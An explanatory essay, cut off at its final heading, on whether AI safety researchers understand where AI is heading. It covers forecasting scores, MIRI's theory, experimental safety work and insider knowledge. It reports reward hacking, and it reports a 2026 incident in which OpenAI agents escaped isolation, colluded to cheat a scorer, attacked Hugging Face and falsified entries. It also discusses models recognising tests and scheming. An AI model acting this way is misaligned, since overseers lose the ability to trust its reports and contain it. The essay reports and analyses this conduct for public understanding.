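# Is the AI safety community out of touch, and how to judge who understands where AI is heading

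## What is the dispute, and who are the parties to it?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), which can write prose and software on request, comes mostly from a handful of companies. Those that train the most capable models are called frontier companies, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community is made up of researchers, forecasters and advocates whose chief concern is severe harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Some of them work at the frontier companies. People who build AI systems and people who warn about them often disagree about what AI will do, how soon it will do it, and who is fit to judge. Critics of the safety community say its theorising is too far removed from practice, while critics of the companies respond that people can't weigh a risk well when they have a fortune at stake.

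Both accusations were widely reported in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned early that month and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), his resignation helped prompt Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems act in line with human values), publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%, a figure that Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* discusses with some dismay. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. In The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026), he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.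 Coxon, Hubinger and Huang all know the industry well, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

### Theory without contact

Huang has pressed the charge of detachment harder than most. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he called fears of extinction a "distraction" and "not grounded on science" in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, released on 23 September 2026. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, by the Chinese financial journalist 董, sets out his reasoning at more length. Huang argues that AI is software with an objective that somebody gave it and no will of its own, so engineers can contain it by isolating it in a closed environment. He adds that a firm that has lost control of a model should not release it. He wants AI labs to follow the example of chip design. He said Nvidia puts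 80% of its research and development resources into verification (checking that a design does what it should), while AI labs put about 80% into capability and 20% into safety evaluation, a ratio he wants them to reverse over time. The figures are his own and look too round to be exact, but his call for a fourfold rise in the share of safety work shows that he sees some danger. He objects to the claim that engineering cannot deal with it.

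Other critics point to different constraints. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, says safety rules threaten small companies that cannot absorb the expense, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. The "tech right", a faction that Texas Public Radio associates with the former White House adviser David Sacks, fears that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Huang rejects competition as an excuse, saying in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that nobody forces a company to launch an unsafe product.

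Some of the criticism concerns politics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that people who predict AI doom treat "fallible human actors as game pieces". Mock thinks their analysis ignores bad faith, impulse and petty rivalry, and so could not anticipate how someone like Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, would behave once he had heard that AI was a decisive turning point in history. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm contrast the way technologies spread in practice with "the frictionless environments of spreadsheets". They say they have no special knowledge of AI, and base their claim to experience on watching earlier technologies, including nuclear power, being put into use.

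"Contact with reality" can mean shipping a product, paying for compliance, facing a rival, dealing with a capricious politician or knowing how inventions spread. A person can have plenty of one kind and none of the others. Frontier companies have a lot of experience shipping products, but that does not obviously help them understand how inventions spread.

People who make this complaint usually use the phrase "ivory tower", whose meaning has changed considerably. In *The Ivory Tower* (2012), the historian of science Steven Shapin traces it from the Song of Songs, where a lover praises a woman's neck as a tower of ivory, to an 1837 French poem in which the critic Sainte-Beuve teased a fellow poet, Alfred de Vigny, for withdrawing from the world as if into his ivory tower. For a century the phrase was used mainly in arguments about artists. Americans began to apply it systematically to universities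 in the late 1930s, when they were debating whether scholars could stand aloof from the fight against fascism, and to science around the Second World War. The New York planner Robert Moses used it in almost exactly the present sense when he complained of "ivory tower planners who have no background of experience".

But Shapin also records "ivory tower" being applied to the builders of a technology. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* advertised itself with the claim that the bomb had shattered scientists' ivory tower of detachment from the consequences of their discoveries. Huang faced a similar criticism after the Klein interview. In TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*, a columnist cited Huang's admission that he does not know his own home address as proof that AI's leaders have lost touch with ordinary life.

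### Judgement with money at stake

The charge against the builders comes in two versions, and they contradict each other.

One suspicion is that money leads companies to play down danger. A former OpenAI researcher told the AI publication Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. The remark appears in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which criticizes both companies and safety researchers. Huang is open to the same suspicion because a slowdown would directly threaten Nvidia's results, as Exame's *CEO da empresa mais valiosa do mundo vê 'zero chance'* (2026) points out.

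In the other version, companies exaggerate the danger for money. Huang said of the AI leaders who issue warnings that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). As Ough (2026) explains it in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, warnings excite investors and frighten the public, and public fear leads to regulation. Regulation then makes new models expensive to develop, which rich firms can afford and newcomers cannot. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier company, called the groundwork for Coxon's warning a "psy op". Within days he posted that "Dario is right" about the need to slow down, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

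Financial interest could explain reassurance about AI as well as alarm, so it can't be used to determine which is false. To get further, one would have to compare people who have that interest with people who lack it. The blogger Scott Alexander tries this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is decent evidence that companies did not invent the worry, but the exact share is less certain. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) looked at a chart of 800 answers from a 2023 survey by Grace's team and found that only about a third put the chance at 10% or more.

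AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* points out that the people raising the alarm may be sincere but wrong, a point missing from most of the September argument. The same is true of people who offer reassurance.

### The groups and their overlaps

Frontier company staff are the obvious builders. Current employees with access to unpublished information are insiders in the useful sense. Everyone else is an outsider, including former employees once their knowledge is out of date. Access varies even within a company, and some staff told Transformer that they had little more than academics do. Insiders also disagree with one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation, according to Texas Public Radio. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023,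 had softened his position by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. Huang is prominent, but his company, Nvidia, supplies chips, and his expertise is closest to hardware.

Safety researchers at AI companies, such as Hubinger, are both builders and safety people, and there are enough of them that the parties can't be divided neatly into those two groups. Transformer reports that companies, along with non-profits that have more money and move faster than universities, do a growing share of safety research, much of which now consists of experiments on working models.

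Some of those non-profits are independent safety organisations. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. Apollo Research and Redwood Research do technical safety work, and METR tests frontier models. Their independence is a matter of degree. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic. Critics quoted by Ough see these people and organisations as a single network. Moskovitz would say that he invested in Anthropic to help steer it.

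Academics are on every side of the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, thinks the warnings are overblown. Until recently, most academics regarded the study of extinction risk as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

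AI ethics scholars are a third camp and often object to the other two. They study harm that AI already does, through biased hiring tools, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper in 2020, so she too has worked inside a large developer. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists believe industry figures too readily, whether they predict wonders or doom, and label everyone else "sceptics".

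Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Few of them build AI, but they can point to the scores of their past predictions as a reason to listen to them, where domain experts rely on their professional knowledge of the subject.

The remaining party, the sceptics, disagree widely among themselves. Marcus doubts that today's methods are anywhere near human-level AI. Huang expects the demand for computing to grow perhaps a billionfold and still sees no chance of doom. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argues that any system is good at some problems and poor at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies that his own case needs only the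 common-sense claim that later models are more intelligent than earlier ones and will at some point pass humans. Doubt about the speed of progress is separate from doubt about extinction, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

AI developers and AI safety advocates have long overlapped. In a 2022 post, Astral Codex Ten compared the situation to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind. Safety researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* finds the same intellectual circles among developers and among the people sounding the alarm. Sorting people into builders and safety people is therefore less useful than asking what each person can see, who pays them, and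 what exactly they are predicting.

### Four kinds of claim

Predictions about AI fall into at least four kinds. Claims about near-term capabilities concern what models will be able to do in the next year or two, and tests can settle many of them within months. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, often human-level performance at most work. Timelines take years or decades to resolve, and even then people may disagree about whether AI has reached that level. A forecast of steady progress, though, implies intermediate predictions that can be checked sooner.

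AI's effects on society take longer to assess than its capabilities. Huang and Hinton disagree about whether AI will replace radiologists. Employment figures will eventually provide evidence, but they also depend on hospital budgets and the demand for scans, and a model that reads images well does not by itself eliminate a job. Catastrophic risk is the hardest to assess, because the decisive evidence would be a catastrophe that perhaps nobody would survive.

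Public statements often combine two questions: when sufficiently powerful AI will arrive, and whether it will kill everyone. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The probability of that is the chance that such AI arrives by 2030, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose one person puts these at 40% and 25%, and another at 10% and 100%. Both get 10% overall, but the first expects fast progress that will probably go well, while the second expects slow progress towards certain disaster. A year of rapid advances should raise the second person's total much more than the first's.

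The headline numbers also measure different things. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade, and Huang's zero is for 2030. According to Smith, Altman once put the risk of extinction from AI at about 2%, with no stated date. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction. The numbers are enough to rank these men from calm to frightened, but not to work out how far they disagree.

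### Scoring a forecast

A standard way to score forecasts that have resolved is to check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty should happen and twenty should not, so a single miss at 80% doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The final score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Ten forecasts of 80%, of which eight come true, average (8 × 0.04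 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. Stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16. Stating 100% gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse because the occasional miss scores a full point.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who can tell the wet days from the dry ones will get a lower, better score, because the Brier score rewards that ability as well as calibration. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if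 both answered the same ones.

The method barely works for forecasts of extinction. If one forecaster gives a 0% chance of extinction by a certain date, another gives 10%, and the date passes without it, they score 0 and 0.01. Survival was certain under the first forecast and 90% likely under the second, so it should raise the odds in favour of the first over the second by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any relevant track record has to come from other predictions, about capabilities, dates and social effects, and it counts only to the extent that skill at those carries over to predicting extinction.

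## Has AI safety research been detached from real systems?

For roughly its first fifteen years, AI safety research had little contact with real systems, mainly because nobody had built one capable enough to be worth studying. Much of it now consists of experiments on the most capable models, so the criticism that researchers are detached from real systems is years out of date as a description of their daily work. The criticism is stronger when applied to the old theory, which still shapes what many people fear and which people have now begun to test against events.

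### Ideal agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to understand very intelligent machines before anyone could build them, so it had to reason about idealised ones. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist outside MIRI, proposed in 2000. AIXI is an agent, meaning it takes actions, observes the results and receives rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) assumed unlimited computing power and asked how the best possible agent would behave.

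His answer treats the world as a computer program that the agent can't see. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far and gives shorter ones more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If one action earns 1 point only if the first program is true, and another earns 3 points only if the second is true, their expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so AIXI takes the first action. The full definition does this sum over all possible programs and looks ahead through every sequence of future actions and observations.

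No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to check, some of them never finish, and no general procedure can tell which ones. Hutter wrote that this "makes an implementation impossible" and offered a cut-down version that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. The computation this version needs still doubles with every bit added to the maximum length. A 300-bit program takes up less space than forty characters of text, but there are about 10^90 possible programs of that length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

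AIXI was attractive because it gave a precise standard. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) presents it as a proposed way to solve AI with infinite computation. In any world that a computer could simulate, AIXI's method of prediction is guaranteed to make only slightly more mistakes than a predictor that knew the world's rules from the start. The theory also appealed to people who wanted to build AI, and Hutter supervised the thesis of DeepMind's Shane Legg.

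Much of MIRI's research was about what AIXI leaves out, though its critics tend to say that it relied on AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller and has no body inside it. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. Its hardware can break, it can alter its own program, and it is far too small to hold a complete model of its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at MIRI, wanted a theory of agents in that position.

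One of Demski and Garrabrant's examples is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about the result of each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It then takes the $5. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Since the agent does not take the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and the absurd proof contains no mistake. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that an agent of this kind will always take the $5 if it searches for long enough.

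This is a real difficulty in saying what it means for a machine to consider an action it won't take, and it is very far from a working chatbot. *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, rates this kind of work as the only part of safety research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. That could be true even if the work has little connection to the AI that companies are now developing. One of its early contributors calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" in the comments and doubts that it has much connection to that AI.

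The research continues on a small scale. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else it observes, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to several agents that learn together. Meanwhile, MIRI has turned to persuading the public. Its recent book and the surrounding publicity are described in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* as something MIRI had never tried before.

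### The turn to experiment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated the worry in a form that machine-learning researchers could test. Its running example is a cleaning robot that could go wrong in several ways without being superintelligent. If its designers reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover up the mess. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The robot might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket while it is learning, behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in, or do shoddy work whenever its owner has no time to check.

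Examples were easy to find. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players.

Because a written scoring rule can go wrong like this, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried learning the rule from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict those choices, and the first is trained to behave in ways the second predicts people will prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took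 less than an hour of human time. This method could also go wrong. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made it look to the human judges as if it were grasping the object.

This technique, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Christiano and Amodei developed it as a safety method, and that it proved essential to building the technology they feared. This history is hard to reconcile with the view that safety research has no practical use.

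By then much of the work had moved into companies, which had the money. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a handful of graphics processors could train a language model, while a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that for much of that time there was still room for work without a commercial use.

### Does safety work need frontier models?

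In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued for doing safety research on frontier models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, need capable models to work. Researchers who have only small models might study the wrong problems and use unsuitable methods. OpenAI made a related argument about release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), saying that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems would give society time to adapt and let the company learn from its mistakes while the stakes were lower.

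Any company can make this argument, including one that simply wants to win. If safety work needs the most capable models, a safety-minded company has to keep up with its rivals, and each time it catches up it gives them a reason to go faster. Anthropic acknowledged this tension in the same document. Transformer more bluntly describes companies that warn about dangerous AI and then insist that they, the good guys, must build it before the bad guys do.

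Safety researchers disagree. Euan McLean interviewed seventeen safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the non-profit FAR AI. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention to AI. Another, Nora Belrose, opposed a pause in AI development, arguing in part that researchers would then have to test their ideas on weak models.

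*What just happened?* makes the harshest version of the complaint. It accuses the safety community of becoming one of the biggest contributors to AI's growing abilities, through its work on scaling up language models and on ChatGPT, while making much less progress on safety. Several commenters asked what would have happened without the community's work. Perhaps making AI more capable was easier than making it safe, in which case other people would have made AI more capable anyway, but nobody would have done the safety work. We can't observe that alternative, so I would not put much trust in anyone's estimate of the difference.

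The argument for frontier access is also overstated. The most widely used safety technique so far began with video games and simulated robots, which a university could have afforded. And a researcher can study a frontier model without building one, though only for as long as the company that built it agrees to give access. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises reading the agents' reasoning. METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run the models and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

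### LeCun's turbojet

Yann LeCun objects that safety research on superhuman AI is premature wherever people do it. In a May 2024 post, he said that nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI to demanding urgent work in 1925 on making long-distance passenger jets safe. He argued that nobody could have done that work before the turbojet existed, and that jets later became extremely safe without any magic recipe, through decades of careful engineering.

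He has a point about MIRI. Its researchers could not know what kind of machine they were trying to make safe, and the machines that arrived looked little like AIXI. But the history of engineering only partly supports him. Commenters on *What just happened?* argued about a similar case, the steam engine. One said that it came more than a century before thermodynamics, the science that explains it. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, and that an earlier engine drew on Denis Papin's research. How much Watt owed to Black is disputed. But Black and Papin were experimenters, as the second commenter granted, so the example favours theory developed alongside machines over theory developed without any to study.

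Jets are a similar case. Engineers had known since the nineteenth century, from broken railway axles, that metal weakens under repeated stress, but they still underestimated the problem in the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators knew from existing theory what to look for, but they needed a real aircraft to find where the weakness was. They found the cause by putting a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurising it repeatedly until it split.

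Engineers could learn from the Comet crashes because there were still people alive to investigate them. LeCun's comparison depends on AI's failures being survivable in the same way. People who fear extinction think the first serious failure could leave no one to learn from it, and the history of jets can't show which view is right.

The argument is also out of date, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face exist and engineers can test them now. LeCun could still say that the turbojet has yet to appear, since he denies that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

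### What safety researchers say about their own field

Nine of McLean's seventeen interviewees thought that the case for AI risk relied too much on certain kinds of theory, chiefly Yudkowsky's early essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Alex Turner complained of long, abstract arguments, loose analogies and a failure to look for tests. His example was Bostrom's warning against reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Bostrom argued that the system would learn to care about the reward itself and seize control of its source. Turner said it was a mistake to treat this as inherent to the method, because what a trained system ends up pursuing should be determined by experiment. Adam Gleave mostly agreed with the critics but warned that the field could overcorrect.

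Four interviewees complained that the research was detached from real systems, and two of them singled out MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that past projects built on theory alone had not worked well and that current ones wouldn't either. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, saying that when it did most of this work there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. That is a good defence of the early work, but Hubinger also said that the best work was now all empirical.

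McLean interviewed people between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them for seniority, variety and availability. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nine is a minimum, because he counted only people who raised the subject. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews include no reply from MIRI to its critics. They are still useful evidence that safety researchers knew about this weakness and were saying so years before the arguments of September 2026.

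Researchers who experiment on today's models can also be out of touch, because those models may differ from the systems that eventually matter. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four did not. Two of the seven said that researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to reach human level, because those were the systems they could study. Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and wondered whether they were repeating the mistake.

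By 2026 the complaint had reversed. *What just happened?* says that safety research now has too little theory and has settled for patching existing systems. Its author once asked how to track alignment progress at Anthropic, and one of the company's most senior alignment researchers suggested using its chatbot, Claude, and seeing how aligned it was.

### How the old warnings have fared

*How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) scores the early theory by comparing texts written before 2015 with what people knew by the summer of 2026. Its compiler, who gives only his first name, Luke, asked Anthropic's Claude to make the assessments. He concludes that both Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk and *Superintelligence* got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. This is thin evidence, because he did not check the assessments, he chose the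 texts, and he had taken part in one of the conversations on the list. His verdict still holds up fairly well when each warning is examined separately.

The warning about scoring rules has proved most accurate. The Hugging Face attack began as a set of cybersecurity tests in which an automated scorer would mark each agent's work. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

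Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The boat that circled for points in 2016 found its trick by trial and error, whereas these agents discussed theirs, divided up the work and attacked another company in the process.

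The investigators inferred the motive from what the agents wrote while they worked. The agents wrote far too much for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they could not be confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

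Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, has worked on AI risk for years, but the details still surprised her. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she had wrong when she began. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately and wanted the answers. She had not expected some of them to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. That last finding fits poorly with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would try to protect itself. The old theory gave reason to expect this general kind of trouble but little idea of what it would look like.

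People disagree about how much the incident proves. Some readers told Platformer that it was a marketing stunt, according to *A big week for AI denialism*, but this is hard to reconcile with the outside investigation and OpenAI's decision to pause some of its own work. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress gives the more mundane explanation that OpenAI triggered the incident by assigning roughly 200 impossible tasks. The economist Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, from a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Cotra thinks the gap between the two is shrinking fast. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50%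 of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also makes the testable prediction that frontier agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about February 2027.

The incident is strong evidence that a capable system under pressure to score well may do harmful things that nobody asked for. It also counts against Jensen Huang's confidence that engineers can contain AI by isolating it, since OpenAI tried this and failed. It is much weaker evidence that AI will one day take over, because someone who regards AI as powerful but badly tested software would also have expected agents to cheat on impossible tests. That person would respond by fixing the tests and the isolation.

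Another old fear was that a machine might behave well while it was being watched and differently afterwards. To do that, it must be able to tell a test from real use, and models increasingly can. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Much of the new experimental research consists of giving a model a situation and watching what it does. If the model can recognise the experiment, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

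A model can recognise a test without deceiving the tester, though, and some researchers think their colleagues are too quick to see deception. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, to the ape language studies of fifty years ago. Hopeful scientists in those studies read too much into what their animals did. The comparison is fair for some of the staged experiments, but it applies less well to the Hugging Face attack, which nobody staged.

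The early theorists were most wrong about the technology. As Bernardi told McLean, they imagined an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles. The systems that arrived instead get most of their capabilities from enormous quantities of human writing. He thinks that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned this from people, which would be a different problem from the one Omohundro described. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that several of the older concerns do not apply to language models. Its author has grown less worried over the past five years for that reason, but still doubts that the work will be finished in time.

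The sharpest dispute is over whether the theorists expected machines to misunderstand people. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. Its owner asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. Critics read stories like this as a prediction that machines would take instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous. Any current chatbot would interpret the request as asking for the mother to be brought out alive, so on that reading the prediction failed.

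MIRI's defenders say that it never predicted this. The problem, they say, was how to make a machine care about what people want, however well it understood them. The record mostly supports them. Rob Bensinger, later of MIRI, titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue its own goal. But they wrongly expected machines to master ordinary language late, perhaps when it was already too dangerous to correct them, and people at MIRI have admitted that they did not foresee how early it would come. Developers have therefore had years to give plain English instructions to systems too weak to do much damage, an advantage the old theory did not allow for.

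However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

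## What do people inside frontier companies know that outsiders do not?

People inside frontier companies use models before release, know how their company trains them and hear about much of what goes wrong. Outsiders may need the company's permission to learn the same things. They know how the Hugging Face agents planned their attack largely because OpenAI let three researchers read the transcripts. How much insiders' access helps them judge where AI is heading depends on how soon everyone else gets the same information. In early 2026 a well-connected outsider was probably only a few months behind, but there are signs that the gap has widened since.

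### The crystal ball

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, estimates that the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier company would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he will know in 2.5 months. He counts only information that helps make AI go well. The estimate comes from a post he wrote with a colleague, *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders, 2026).

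The crystal ball would show him coming papers, releases and gossip from the whole field, while the job would show him one company in depth, including some things that might stay secret for years. He thinks the two would be about equally useful, but this doesn't mean that company secrets come out after 2.5 months.

How far ahead the crystal ball must look to match a job at a frontier company also depends on who is choosing between them. Shlegeris talks to frontier company researchers all the time, hears the rumours and occasionally receives what look like leaks. Someone who follows AI through newspapers would see only future newspapers in the crystal ball, so they would need to see much further ahead.

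The estimate is one person's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. The median answer from company staff he has asked was similar, which is mildly reassuring, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like somebody to run a proper survey. The estimate also covers only information and leaves out the advantage of practice. A commenter on Buck and Anders objected that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading about other people's.

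### Safety training and behaviour under pressure

Buck and Anders think the most important inside knowledge concerns safety practice. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, what tends to go wrong, and how the company fixes it and prevents misuse. Buck and Anders's main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know little about how frontier companies combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. This could matter a great deal if, for example, rewarding a model for finishing tasks weakens what it has learned about honesty.

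One commenter replied that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and Anthropic has written about its models' characters. Outsiders can learn from a specification what a company wants from its model, but they would also need to know how the company trains the model to comply and how often the model still doesn't comply.

Seeing all this does not seem to push insiders towards one view of catastrophic risk. Some employees Shlegeris knows moderately changed their minds about the danger after learning how their company trains models and handles problems. Others told him the private information made little difference. Insiders' views of the risk may therefore depend more on public arguments than on private information.

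Insiders can also watch how their colleagues behave under pressure, such as whether managers take a worrying test result seriously when a launch is due. Little of this is secret the way a training method is, but it is hard to judge from outside and may differ between companies. Outsiders tend to learn about it in fragments, after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. Those are one side's allegations, but courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, so outsiders may learn more from the case than they could by asking.

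### Unreleased models

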